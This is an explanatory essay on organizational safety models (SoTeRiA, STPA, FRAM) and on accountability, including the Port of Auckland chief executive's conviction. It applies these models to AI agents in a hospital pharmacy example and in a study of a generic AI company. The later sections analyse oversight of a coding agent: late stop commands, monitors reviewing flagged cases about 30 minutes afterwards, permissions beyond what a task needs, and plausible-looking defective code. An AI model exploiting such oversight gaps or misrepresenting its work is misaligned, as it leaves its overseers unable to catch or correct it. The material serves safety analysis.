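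The links still need numbers, and most of the evidence about organizations is in prose. Pence and colleagues therefore used text mining, which is the use of software to extract information from large collections of documents. They first built a causal model and a baseline estimate from academic articles, industry procedures and regulatory standards. They then updated the baseline with reports of events at a particular site. Their case study was training at a nuclear power plant. They wanted to guide the search with theory because analysts who rely only on data can mistake coincidence for cause.

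In a simplified example with invented figures, the literature suggests that training is inadequate in 1 case out of 10, and the analyst gives this as much weight as 10 observations. The software then searches 60 of the plant's reports and finds inadequate training in 15. The updated estimate is (1 + 15) / (10 + 60), or about 23%.

The estimate's main weakness is that it relies on staff to report problems. If the staff of a badly run plant stopped reporting them, the estimate would become more favourable. The Port of Auckland's board received incident figures with a warning about this risk. Software that extracted the figures without the warning would have made the port look safer than it was.

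### Are these effects already in the data?

One objection to SoTeRiA is that failure records already include the effects of management. An airline's measured engine failure rate, for example, reflects its training, budgets and culture, so adding a separate organizational factor would count their effects twice.

The objection is correct for a stable organization that wants only an average. In the staffing example, reviewers do miss 20% of faults. But the figure becomes wrong as soon as the company changes. If it cuts staff so that the team is always short, the miss rate rises to 50%, and the records will not show the rise until the missed faults surface. Managers also cannot tell from the average what to fix, whereas Pence and colleagues want to rank an organization's weaknesses by their effect on risk.

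A further problem arises when a second reviewer checks the same work. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults on average, an analyst who assumes independence will expect both to miss 4%. But the reviewers are short-staffed at the same times. Each misses 50% of faults during those periods, which make up a quarter of the total, and 10% otherwise, so both miss 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.5², or 7%. The analyst could not detect this from separate records for each reviewer, and would need records of the faults that both missed.

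Critics also doubt that anyone can measure something like safety culture well enough to put it into a calculation. This objection is harder to answer, because although text mining replaces some of the expert guesswork, an expert still has to decide which words in a report count as evidence of poor training. The airline and nuclear examples show that the calculation can be done, but not that its results are right. It seems safer to use these models to compare options, such as more training against more staff, than to quote the probabilities they produce.

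SoTeRiA would also need an extension to cover most AI agents. Pence and colleagues modelled a single organization and left models of several interacting organizations for later work. A company that uses an AI agent usually depends on at least one other organization, the vendor, whose decisions it can't see.

### Accountability by control

Ko argues that people can still be held accountable when the causes of an accident are spread across an organization, and that accountability should follow control rather than visibility. The most visible person is usually the one closest to the harm, such as the safety driver whom prosecutors charged after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Ko wants investigators to trace who controlled the conditions behind an accident, looking downward to the worker, sideways to engineers and purchasers, and upward to executives. Each person answers only for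 what they had the authority, knowledge and resources to affect, and one person's accountability does not cancel another's.

Ko distinguishes three forms of accountability. *Consequence accountability* comes after a failure, when somebody is disciplined or sued. *Ownership accountability* is voluntary, as when a leader says that they are ultimately responsible, and it depends on the leader's character. *Design accountability* comes before a failure, when the organization records who controls each part of the work, who checks it and who may pause it. HAOP relies on design accountability because it is the only form an organization can build in advance.

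But tracing accountability to the people and bodies with control is difficult when a decision came from the organization's procedures and no individual really made it. This problem arose in the court case over the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against the company collapsed in 1990 because the evidence did not show that anyone senior enough to represent it was personally guilty. Pettit cites the ferry in arguing that the law should hold companies responsible in their own right. He and List argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. Many companies meet these conditions. Punishing a company need not excuse anyone who works there.

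Ko allows "governing bodies" as well as individuals to be accountable, which covers a board that votes badly. It is less clear who would answer for the port's handling of the crew proposal, because managers, executives and directors each controlled part of it.

If control brings accountability, a cautious executive may decide to control as little as possible. New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 addresses this by requiring people to manage a risk to the extent that they can, *or would reasonably be expected to*, influence and control it. An executive therefore can't escape the duty by keeping out of operations. HAOP would be stronger with a similar clause.

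### The chief executive's conviction

Ko's main legal example is the prosecution of Tony Gibson, who was chief executive of the port when Kalati died. Under the 2015 Act, senior figures known as officers must exercise due diligence to ensure that their company meets its safety duties. They must act as a reasonable officer would in the same circumstances. After a seven-week trial, the District Court convicted Gibson of failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the port had a clear and effective exclusion zone around its cranes and to verify that people kept to it. The court acquitted him over changes the port had made to the lashers' supervision during the pandemic. It fined him NZ$130,000 and ordered him to pay NZ$60,000 in costs. Maritime NZ's *High Court dismisses Tony Gibson appeal* (2026) confirms that the High Court upheld the verdict and the sentence.

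The case allows a partial test of accountability by control, because Gault describes what several people and groups at the port controlled.

| Who | What they controlled | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The foreman | Where the lashers worked, and whether to stop the crane | The company accepted liability for the foreman's decision |
| Senior managers below Gibson | Whether the proposal for new crews went ahead in 2019 | Not charged |
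| Gibson | How the port managed its critical risks and checked the results | Convicted |
| The board | Strategy and priorities, such as putting contractors first | Not charged |
| The company | The system of work as a whole | Pleaded guilty to two charges |

The conviction supports Ko's view in an important respect. Gibson was not near the crane and did not know that the night shift was breaking the rule, but he knew that work under suspended containers was dangerous. He had also been on notice since a fatal accident in 2018 that the port had trouble monitoring work-as-done. His report of June 2020 recorded only 13 observations of lashers on the day shift in May and 8 on the night shift. Gault held that a reasonable officer would have recognized the shortfall and done more to measure compliance. According to *Appeal dismissed*, an article by the law firm Lane Neave, the High Court agreed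 that the failure to monitor the night shift properly was among the omissions most directly linked to the death.

Gibson had worked to improve safety, which makes the result harsher and more informative. He ran 30 workshops a year to hear from staff. After he saw workers handling locks on containers suspended over the wharf, he began looking for a safer method, and a trainer called the resulting platforms one of the best things the port ever did for safety. Gault criticized the prosecution for understating such efforts, but held that acting reasonably in most matters does not excuse an unreasonable omission in another.

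Dekker testified for the defence and warned the court about hindsight. Gault accepted the warning but still upheld the conviction. The two positions are compatible because the court asked whether a reasonable officer would have wanted better information about the night shift beforehand. It did not need to find that anyone could have predicted Kalati's death.

Ko says that New Zealand courts "have already done exactly this" in tracing accountability to control at the level of governance. That overstates the ruling somewhat. Gault saw no meaningful line between governance and management in an officer's duty, and Gibson's job included both. Gault also warned against treating a chief executive as a proxy for the company, and declined to set out general principles beyond the wording of the Act. Nor did the prosecution extend to everyone who had control. Gibson's lawyers suggested that the regulator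 had singled him out, but the court had to decide only whether he had met his own duty. The case therefore shows that a senior person who controlled the conditions can be held accountable, but it gives little guidance on how to divide accountability among several such people.

A conviction is also consequence accountability, the form Ko relies on least. But Gibson's failure was a design failure, because the port had no adequate way to find out whether people were following its rule.

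### What the case means for AI

The ruling concerns a risk of death or serious injury to workers, so it would have little bearing on a coding agent that deletes a customer's database. It does not address AI, and does not establish that an AI system is a performer or that a vendor answers for what its agent does.

The analogy is still useful where an AI agent affects physical safety. Many companies rely on a rule that a person must review the agent's output. Like the three-container rule, that rule works only if people follow it, and managers may have little idea whether they do. On Gault's reasoning, an officer could not assume that reviewers were catching faults and would need some credible measure, such as how many planted faults the reviewers miss.

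Doing what other companies do may also not be enough. Defence witnesses said that Gibson was doing at least as much as his counterparts in New Zealand. Gault held that such evidence is relevant and that the trial judge had discounted it too readily. But he also held that common practice may itself fall short of what is reasonable. This matters for AI agents because few companies have much experience of supervising them.

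However, an amendment that received royal assent in July 2026 will limit an officer's due diligence to their governance role from 1 April 2027, according to Simpson Grierson's *Health and safety reform becomes law*. Before the November 2026 election, the Labour Party promised to repeal it if elected. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, thinks the principles in Gibson's case may survive the reform. Under the amended Act, a similar prosecution would probably depend on whether checking the night shift belongs to governance or to daily operations, a distinction Gault did not find meaningful. A chief executive who never asked how many faults the AI's reviewers were missing could also argue that such checks belong to daily operations.

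## Modelling interaction as control and feedback

The Port of Auckland had a rule about working near its cranes, but its managers had little information about whether the night shift followed it. A control engineer would call this an instruction without adequate feedback. Leveson built STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) around loops of instruction and feedback. In STAMP, safety means keeping a system within certain limits. An accident happens when the people, software and organizations responsible for those limits do not enforce them, even if no part has broken.

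A *safety constraint* is one of these limits, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft. A *controller* is anyone or anything that gives instructions, called *control actions*, and receives feedback about their effect. A controller's *process model* is its picture of the state of whatever it controls. The *control structure* is the arrangement of all the controllers, with those that have more authority placed higher. Leveson and Thomas interpret control broadly, to include machine interlocks, maintenance procedures, insurance, the courts and workplace culture.

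In a 2012 accident in Moscow, two controllers, the aircraft's automatic system and its pilots, had the wrong process model. The Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The automatic system behaved as if the plane were still in the air and did not deploy the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment.

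### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a way to apply this model before an accident, while a companion method, CAST, is for investigating accidents afterwards. Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps.

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance. The word "unsafe" should not appear in a hazard, because the analyst has to specify what it means.
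2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws the controllers, their control actions and the feedback they receive. An arrow means that a channel for instructions exists. It does not mean that anyone obeys them.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** A control action is unsafe if, in a particular context and a worst-case environment, it will lead to a hazard. There are four types: the controller does not give a necessary action, gives a harmful one, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
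4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst looks for reasons why a controller might act unsafely. It may have broken down, followed a poor decision rule, received a bad instruction from another controller, or had a wrong process model. The analyst also considers how a correct instruction might not take effect.

In the third step, whether a control action is unsafe depends on the context. Braking, for example, is dangerous during a normal takeoff but necessary after landing. STPA also differs from PRA in using no probabilities. An analyst keeps an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard would usually catch it, because in the worst case the safeguard fails.

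### A pharmacy with three controllers

An invented example from a hospital pharmacy shows how the steps apply. An AI agent reads prescriptions, calculates doses and has a machine fill the orders. A pharmacist reviews each filled order before it goes to the ward, and a manager supervises both the agent and the pharmacist. The loss to prevent is harm to a patient. The two hazards are that the pharmacy releases a dose outside the right range for the patient and that it releases an urgent drug too late.

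The control structure has four loops.

- The manager sets the number of orders that the pharmacist must review per hour, and gets a weekly report of orders completed and errors recorded.
- The manager decides which drugs the agent may handle, and sees the agent's output in the same report.
- The pharmacist can release an order, send it back or pause the agent. The feedback is the filled order and a one-line explanation of the dose, written by the agent.
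- The agent tells the machine what to fill, and the machine reports the product and quantity.

Doctors and nurses are outside this model, so their prescriptions and notes are inputs to it. The table gives one example of each type of unsafe control action.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not have an antibiotic filled when a patient with sepsis needs it within the hour | Late drug |
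| Given | The pharmacist releases an order when the dose is more than double the right one for the child | Wrong dose |
| Wrong time | The pharmacist pauses the agent after its faulty orders have reached the wards | Wrong dose |
| Wrong duration | The manager ends a period of double checking before anyone has tested the agent's new version | Wrong dose |

The second row describes the dose as too high, even if the pharmacist thinks it is fine. Leveson and Thomas insist that the third step record actual conditions and that mistaken beliefs go in the fourth step, as possible causes.

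Suppose the child weighs 44 pounds, or about 20 kilograms. A nurse entered "44" in the record without a unit, and the agent treated it as kilograms. Its arithmetic and its explanation, "standard dose for 44 kg", were both correct for a child of that weight. The cause in the agent is therefore a wrong process model based on ambiguous input.

The pharmacist read the explanation and found that the dose matched the weight. The agent's previous few hundred orders had been right, so the pharmacist assumed that the agent had also checked the weight against the child's age. The pharmacist's process model was wrong too, but about the agent rather than the child.

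The manager had set a target of 60 orders an hour, which leaves one minute for each. The weekly report showed few errors, which seemed to justify the target, but it included only the errors that somebody noticed. A pharmacist who missed more errors would therefore have made the report look better. The organizational cause is a lack of feedback about how well the review works.

Each cause suggests a different remedy. The record could require a unit, the pharmacist's screen could show the child's age beside the weight, and the manager could receive a miss rate based on planted faults. The analyst should also ask what happens when the pharmacist does the right thing. For example, if the pharmacist pauses the agent when the machine already has 20 orders in its queue, the machine may keep filling them.

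### What the uniform treatment gains and hides

In this analysis, the manager, the pharmacist and the agent are all controllers with a process model. Leveson and Thomas write that humans are "treated in the same way as other types of system components". A person's process model is usually called a mental model, and the decision rule may be a written procedure or a habit, but the analyst asks the same questions about each controller.

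The main advantage is that the analyst can trace a cause from one performer to another. In a human reliability analysis, the manager's target would be a performance shaping factor that makes the pharmacist more likely to err, whereas in STPA the manager is a controller who chose the target using poor information and would choose differently with better information.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process. The pharmacy's agent has both roles in the same model, since the pharmacist controls the agent, which controls the machine.

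An AI system's role can change with an organization's policy even if the software stays the same. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, found this when they applied STPA to three AI systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin dosing system, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The sepsis system was meant to advise doctors, but if a hospital required doctors to use it, it would constrain their decisions and effectively become a controller. They drew on this work to develop PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for applying STPA to AI development and operation.

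PHASE keeps the four steps but broadens the losses to include, for example, loss of privacy or creativity. It also adds a loss scenario that analysts of conventional equipment seldom consider, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what the system can do faster than anyone adapts the safeguards. Another common scenario in the case studies was a missing feedback loop between the team that built a model and the group that had collected its data at a different time. The guideline has a narrow basis because the lead author carried out all three analyses, although a pilot study helped to refine it.

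The uniform treatment also hides differences in how an analyst can learn what each process model contains. Engineers can look up what a brake controller takes as evidence of landing, and an investigator can ask a pharmacist what they thought. With an AI agent, the analyst knows the inputs and outputs but has to infer the process model. "It treated 44 as kilograms" is a good hypothesis, but someone should test it by running the agent again with the unit filled in. An organization's process model is uncertain for another reason. If a committee set the hourly target, its members may have understood the pharmacy differently.

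A control diagram also does not show how often a controller makes mistakes, or whether two controllers tend to make the same ones. If an analyst added a second copy of the agent as a checker, it would look just as independent in the diagram as a second pharmacist. The analyst therefore still needs the behaviour profiles described earlier, because STPA can help identify which errors matter but not how likely they are.

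### Why teams do not fit a strict hierarchy

In the pharmacy, the manager has authority over the pharmacist, who has authority over the agent. Many teams have no such hierarchy. Two pilots swap tasks during a flight, and a nurse who notices a wrong dose tells the doctor. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) similarly argues that people increasingly cooperate with autonomous systems instead of giving them one-way instructions, and that each side has its own decision loop, possibly at a very different speed. An agent might take two seconds to fill an order that the pharmacist needs a minute to check.

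STPA does not require a strict hierarchy. Leveson and Thomas allow controllers on the same level, communication between them, and controllers that bypass the level below. They also warn that when several people can stop an operation, each may assume that somebody else will. The difficulty is mostly in the third step, where the analyst usually examines one controller's actions at a time. An action that is safe alone may be dangerous in combination with a colleague's. An experienced analyst can write the colleague's action into the context, but basic STPA gives little guidance on finding all the combinations that matter. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents, with controllers that are part human and part AI, or with no single controller.

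### STPA-Coordination

Johnson introduced the first of two extensions for teams, STPA-Coordination, in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson. Johnson argued that when people or machines make interdependent decisions, safety depends partly on how well they coordinate. STPA-Coordination adds steps in which the analyst considers four ways coordination can be flawed and nine elements it needs, including clear authority, communication, predictability and a common understanding of the task.

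Johnson tried the method on a plan to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside military and civil traffic. It produced recommendations and scenarios in which poor coordination led to a hazard that were not in the official hazard analysis. Johnson reported a similar advantage over the official investigations of a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile in Iraq.

In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) applied STPA-Coordination to a Norwegian course that certifies drone swarm operators. Trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between the roles of mission operator, who assigned tasks, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. After role changes, trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, which delayed tasks. Frequent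 alerts such as "new detection" sometimes caused them to miss other cues. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize and whether it would continue its task.

These problems involved no broken drone or obviously incompetent trainee, so a list of component failures would probably have left them out. But the researchers did not apply another method to the same sessions, and instructors could have noticed much of this without any formal analysis. STPA-Coordination contributed by linking the observations to specific changes, such as an interface that shows who has command authority.

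### STPA-Teaming

In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) examined how teams are organized in more detail, describing the relationship between two controllers along seven structural dimensions. The last column of the table applies each dimension to the pharmacist and the agent.

| Dimension | Range | Pharmacist and agent |
|---|---|---|
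| Types of controller | Two humans, two machines, or one of each | One of each |
| Hierarchy | Supervisor, peer or a mix | Mostly supervisor |
| Intent | Cooperative, mixed or adversarial | Cooperative |
| Connectivity | Connected to everyone, to some, or to nobody | Connected to each other, but not to the wards |
| Information exchange | Messages, observation, or only prediction | Messages |
| Roles | Prescribed, changing or improvised | Prescribed, except in a rush |
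| Origins | Designed together, or first meeting in use | First meeting in use, because a vendor built the agent |

These dimensions affect which of nine *collaborative control dynamics* can occur. A pharmacy might show them as follows.

| Dynamic | Example |
|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | The pharmacist and the agent agree on who will deal with a changed prescription |
| Mutually closing control loops | The agent has an order filled, but only the pharmacist can see whether the right box is in the tray |
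| Cognitive alignment | Both use the same weight for the same child |
| Shared authority | Either can cancel an order |
| Transfer of authority | The pharmacist hands all repeat prescriptions to the agent |
| Dynamic authority | The agent may handle more drugs at night than during the day |
| Dynamic hierarchy | In a rush, the agent begins to assign work to the pharmacist |
| Dynamic membership | A second agent joins for the evening |
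| Dynamic connectivity | A network fault cuts the agent off from patients' records |

Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. On average, systems not yet in service had more of these dynamics than those in use. The researchers caution that the sample does not represent all systems, but it suggests that designers are planning more complicated forms of teamwork than safety analysts have dealt with so far.

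Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) then developed STPA-Teaming, in which the analyst searches for unsafe combinations of control actions. Suppose a doctor changes a prescription, so the old order must be cancelled and the new one filled. The pharmacist and the agent can each do either task, both or neither, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. If a second cancellation does no harm, the six safe combinations are those in which at least one of them cancels the old order and exactly one fills the new one. Among the combinations in which the old order is cancelled and the pharmacist fills the new one, half are safe and half produce a double dose because the agent fills it too.

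The analyst looks for four problems of authority. In a *gap*, neither the pharmacist nor the agent fills the new order because each leaves it to the other. In an *overlap*, both fill it. A *transfer* can go wrong if the pharmacist hands the job to the agent halfway through and the agent repeats a step. A *mismatch* arises if the pharmacist expects the agent to cancel the old order, but the manager has withdrawn the agent's permission. The sequence of actions also matters, because a nurse may give the patient both drugs if the new one leaves the pharmacy before anybody cancels the old one.

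The number of combinations grows quickly. With n controllers that can each take the same m actions, there are 2^(nm) combinations before the analyst considers timing. Three controllers with four actions each have 4,096. Kopeikin therefore wrote an algorithm that groups combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the search.

In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, STPA-Teaming revealed causes of hazards that an earlier analysis of the same system had not found. This result and Johnson's are encouraging, but in both cases the person who invented the method also applied it. A second analysis of almost any system will find something new, particularly if the analyst is looking for coordination problems. A stronger test would give two equally skilled groups the same system and amount of time, with only one group using the extension.

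### A generic AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied control analysis to a company that develops advanced AI and uses its own coding agent internally. The company is generic. The researchers assembled it from AI developers' public safety documents and from legislation, and assumed that it had reasonable safeguards such as access controls, monitoring and human code review. (They also used FRAM, which deals with everyday variability.)

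One of their methods, STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), comes from a 2015 MIT thesis and is meant for systems that exist only as a plan. The analyst reads a description of how the system should operate and checks whether every control loop is complete, the responsibilities are adequate and the controllers can coordinate. Developers do not publish such a description, so the researchers wrote one. It had 15 controllers: six human roles, five AI systems and four pieces of infrastructure.

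The analysis produced about 50 points on which the description was incomplete or inconsistent. The public documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and code review but much less so about who sets policy. Four control actions had no named owner:

- keeping the policy on what the agent may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing the quarterly summaries that California law requires
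- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

Automated tools enforced the access policy, but the documents did not identify who wrote it. Code reviewers judged one change at a time, so they would have had trouble noticing if the whole policy had loosened over several months. The researchers also found that a named safety officer could approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but that nobody had the power to restrict its use. The second claim seems slightly overstated, since their own list gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. It is still unclear who could withdraw a model that employees were already using.

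These are gaps in the public record, and they may not exist inside any company. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this and treat each gap as something developers should disclose. Ko's "design accountability" requires a company to record who may pause the work, and outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether AI developers have done so.

The researchers also carried out an STPA with three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The controlled process was the company's codebase. They considered seven control actions and found 22 ways these could be unsafe. For example, the engineer might not reduce the agent's permissions when they exceed what the task requires, or the agent might start writing code before it has the full specification.

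They paid particular attention to a stop command that the safety team gives too late, after the agent has already produced harmful output. The team may recognize the danger but have to wait for approval, or the warning may be delayed or stuck in a queue on its way to the team. In both cases, everyone may be competent and the stop command may work perfectly.

In the researchers' description, a person reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction has ended, when it may be too late to stop anything. PocketOS lost three months of data in nine seconds. Training reviewers to react faster would not close a gap of that size. The researchers require oversight to be faster than the agent in any action that matters for safety. If it is not, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up. Testing the model alone could not have produced this useful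 result.

The list of causes is less well supported. A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios, and a second instance of the model grouped them into 35 general patterns. The researchers checked the scenarios, but they describe the patterns as candidates and do not rank them by likelihood or severity. They also accept that other analysts might have derived a different control structure from the same documents.

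### Why people behave as they do

One criticism of control models is that they neglect why people behave as they do. The analyst can record that the pharmacist released a wrong dose and what information was missing, but the diagram has no obvious place for the pharmacist's wish to finish on time, loyalty to colleagues or fear of annoying the manager. The word "control" can also suggest that the remedy is closer supervision.

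Leveson and Thomas reasonably reply that control is not the same as obedience. They count incentives as a form of control and accept that people sometimes disregard an instruction for good reasons. In an example from the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals held up in real aircraft. The pilots braked harder and for longer in the simulator because it did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as a real aircraft comes to a stop. Blaming the pilots or buying stronger pedals would not have addressed this cause. The pilots' behaviour made sense given what they could see, which is Dekker's local rationality expressed in terms of feedback.

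Several patterns in the study of the AI company also involve motives and habits. A controller may know the safe action but be personally worse off for taking it, assume that another controller will deal with the problem, or become used to warnings that no harm has followed so far. STPA can therefore include such causes.

The reply is most convincing when people act on poor information, and weaker when they know the facts and still take the risk. A reviewer who has worked out that a full check takes more time than it saves may have an accurate process model. The lashers at the Port of Auckland broke the three-container rule because of social pressure within the crew, not because they lacked feedback about the crane. An analyst could record this as a flawed decision rule, but the method offers little help in discovering it, so the analyst would have to learn about the pressure from the lashers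 themselves. Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with a single "flight crew" instead of two or three separate pilots, and grouping the lashers in the same way would hide the pressure they put on one another.

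## Modelling interaction as variability in normal work

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) can represent the pressure that the lashers at the Port of Auckland put on one another. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) counts colleagues' expectations, along with plans and procedures, among the things that regulate work. The crew's habits would therefore appear in the model alongside the three-container rule. Hollnagel first described FRAM in 2004 as a model of accidents. It has since become a method in which the analyst describes how people normally do a job, then uses that description to work out how the job could go wrong.

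### Functions and couplings

The basic unit of a FRAM model is a *function*, an activity that produces some result. The analyst describes each function using up to six *aspects*. In the invented hospital pharmacy, the pharmacist's review of an order might look like this.

| Aspect | Meaning | Reviewing an order |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A filled order |
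| Output | The result | An order released or sent back |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | A doctor has signed the prescription |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The patient's record; the pharmacist's knowledge |
| Control | What regulates it | The dosing guideline; colleagues' expectations |
| Time | When it must happen, or how fast | One minute per order |

A *coupling* exists when the output of one function is an aspect of another. For example, the agent's filled order is the input to the pharmacist's review. Every aspect must be the output of some function, so the one-minute limit must be too, in this case of the manager's setting of the hourly target. Tracing aspects to their sources in this way keeps bringing the organization into the model. To stop the model from growing indefinitely, the analyst can treat a function as a *background function*, whose output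 stays constant during the period under study. If the manager might change the target in that period, setting it becomes a *foreground function*, and the analyst has to ask what it depends on.

The lines in a FRAM diagram show possible couplings. To study a particular day or accident, the analyst works out which couplings were active and in what order.

### How ordinary variations combine

Hollnagel bases the method on the idea that work goes well and badly for much the same reasons. Procedures never cover everything, so people adjust to the conditions they find. Because time and information are limited, their adjustments are approximate. They are usually close enough, and few are bad enough to count as failures. But variations in several functions can coincide and amplify one another. Hollnagel calls this *functional resonance*, by analogy with the way small, well-timed pushes make a swing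 go high. Variations can also dampen one another.

The *Herald of Free Enterprise* accident illustrates this. If the assistant boatswain didn't get to the bow doors, a first officer who stayed on deck could notice. The first officer leaving early usually did no harm, because the assistant boatswain closed the doors anyway. On the day of the accident both happened, and the captain had no indicator light that could have dampened their effect.

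The analyst looks for such combinations by rating each output for timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and precision. A *precise* output meets the needs of the next function, and an *acceptable* one requires some adjustment. An *imprecise* output is incomplete, wrong or ambiguous, like the child's weight that a nurse entered as "44" without a unit. Whoever receives it has to check or interpret it, which takes time they may need for something else.

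### Three types of function

Hollnagel sorts functions into three types and gives each a typical variability.

| Type | Default variability | Internal sources | External sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological | Little | Workings too complicated to understand fully; wear | Poor maintenance; misuse; conditions outside the design limits |
| Human | Frequent and large | Fatigue, stress, biased judgement | Peer pressure; the organization's demands |
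| Organizational | Infrequent but large | Communication, culture, organizational memory | Regulation, customers, commercial pressure |

Oda, Kusakabe and colleagues, in a paper in *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (Macedo and Pierce, 2022), explicitly describe FRAM's division of functions into human, technological and organizational as a classification by performer. FRAM therefore had these three kinds of performer well before Ko's framework. Hollnagel also treats organizational functions as functions of the system itself, not just of the people in it.

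The classification is a convenience, and Hollnagel claims no deep theory behind it. But it is built into FRAM's official software. An analyst can mark a function as technological, human, organizational or undefined, according to *FMV instructions* (2024). Hollnagel gives an "intelligent" assistant as an example of a technical system, so an AI agent would start with the same default as simpler technical systems, such as a washing machine.

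### What a fourth type would have to specify

Carlucci and colleagues also applied FRAM to their generic AI company and had to override this default for its coding agent. They describe the agent's output as varying as often and as widely as a person's, but at machine speed and without the social accountability and situational awareness that restrain people. They suggest extending FRAM to cover functions that are neither human nor technological in the traditional sense, but do not develop the extension.

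The override departs from FRAM less than it seems to, because Hollnagel tells analysts to assume stable technology only if they have no reason to think otherwise. Deciding what to assume instead is harder. FRAM's default for humans has roughly the right frequency and size of variation for AI agents, but an analyst who used it would look for human causes such as fatigue and peer pressure.

An earlier FRAM model, in *Teaming with industrial cobots* (Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues, 2021), had already treated machines as agents. It represented a worker drilling with a mobile robot as 23 functions, coloured by who or what performed them. The model showed that the worker's two-handed grip on the robot's arm also affected how its base moved. But the scenario was hypothetical and the robot followed fixed rules about its modes, so the model helps little in describing a machine whose behaviour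 varies.

A fourth type of function, for AI agents, would need two timescales of variability. An agent can give different results each time it does the same task, and an update can change every copy overnight. Its variability therefore combines the quick variation of human functions with the rare, large shifts of organizational ones. The new type would also need its own list of sources of variability. Carlucci and colleagues name internal sources such as random sampling, limited ability, helpfulness that overrides caution, and training objectives that may conflict with security. External sources include the developer's request, the system prompt, the agent's permissions and the code it reads.

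The analyst must also know what the agent does with poor input. A pharmacist who notices a weight without a unit can phone the ward, which dampens the variation. The pharmacy's agent assumed kilograms and carried on, so its output gave no sign that the input had been ambiguous. Tests that reword an agent's instructions, like those of Rabanser and colleagues, measure part of how an agent responds to variation in its input.

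The most important addition would be how noticeable the agent's errors are. On Hollnagel's scale, an imprecise output slows down whoever receives it. Subtly wrong code may speed that person up, because it looks finished. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent about half as long on tasks where they missed a hidden defect as on tasks where they caught one. An analyst who recorded only the size of the errors would expect the reviewer to slow down when the reviewer is likely to speed up.

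Some of the variation lies in the interactions between functions. Saurin and Patriarca argue in *A taxonomy of interactions in socio-technical systems* that FRAM models should include the variability of interactions as well as outputs. This would help analysts model a correct warning that sometimes reaches the reviewer too late, or an AI reviewer that misses the same kinds of errors as the agent.

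### What an agent does and what it discloses

*WAx* (Patriarca, Falegnami and colleagues, 2021) addresses the related problem of where an analyst's knowledge of the work comes from. The framework is for *cyber-socio-technical systems*, in which software with some autonomy works alongside people and physical equipment. Its name is short for "Work-As-x", because it adds several varieties to work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Work-as-prescribed is what the organization's procedures require, work-as-disclosed is what someone conveys about the work, and work-as-observed is an observer's picture of it.

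The framework also distinguishes the *sharp-end operator*, who does the work, from the *blunt-end operator*, who has a stake in it and may set its conditions, and from the analyst. A machine can be the sharp-end operator, with a "software mental model" in place of a person's. For a coding agent, the system prompt would be work-as-prescribed, its edits and commands work-as-done, and its logs and explanations work-as-disclosed. A reviewer who reads only the explanation may be wrong about what the agent did.

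The framework allows that some of what a machine "knows" can be inspected directly. That is reasonable for a conventional program but optimistic for a language model, whose written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached an answer. The researchers checked the framework mainly by discussing it among themselves and with other academics, so it is best treated as a vocabulary.

### A coding agent in six functions

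Carlucci and colleagues divided the use of the coding agent into four foreground functions and two background ones.

| Function | Performed by | How the output can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software using the agent | Developer | From clear tasks and careful approvals to vague tasks and approvals by reflex |
| Generate and run code changes | Agent | From correct code to subtle security defects with a plausible explanation |
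| Integrate changes into the codebase | Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer | From careful review to a quick glance |
| Monitor the agent | Automated monitor and human analyst | Missed problems, false alarms, late risk scores |
| Provide infrastructure | Platform engineers | Assumed constant |
| Set policies and permissions | Safety team, leadership and security staff | Assumed constant, except when studying drift |

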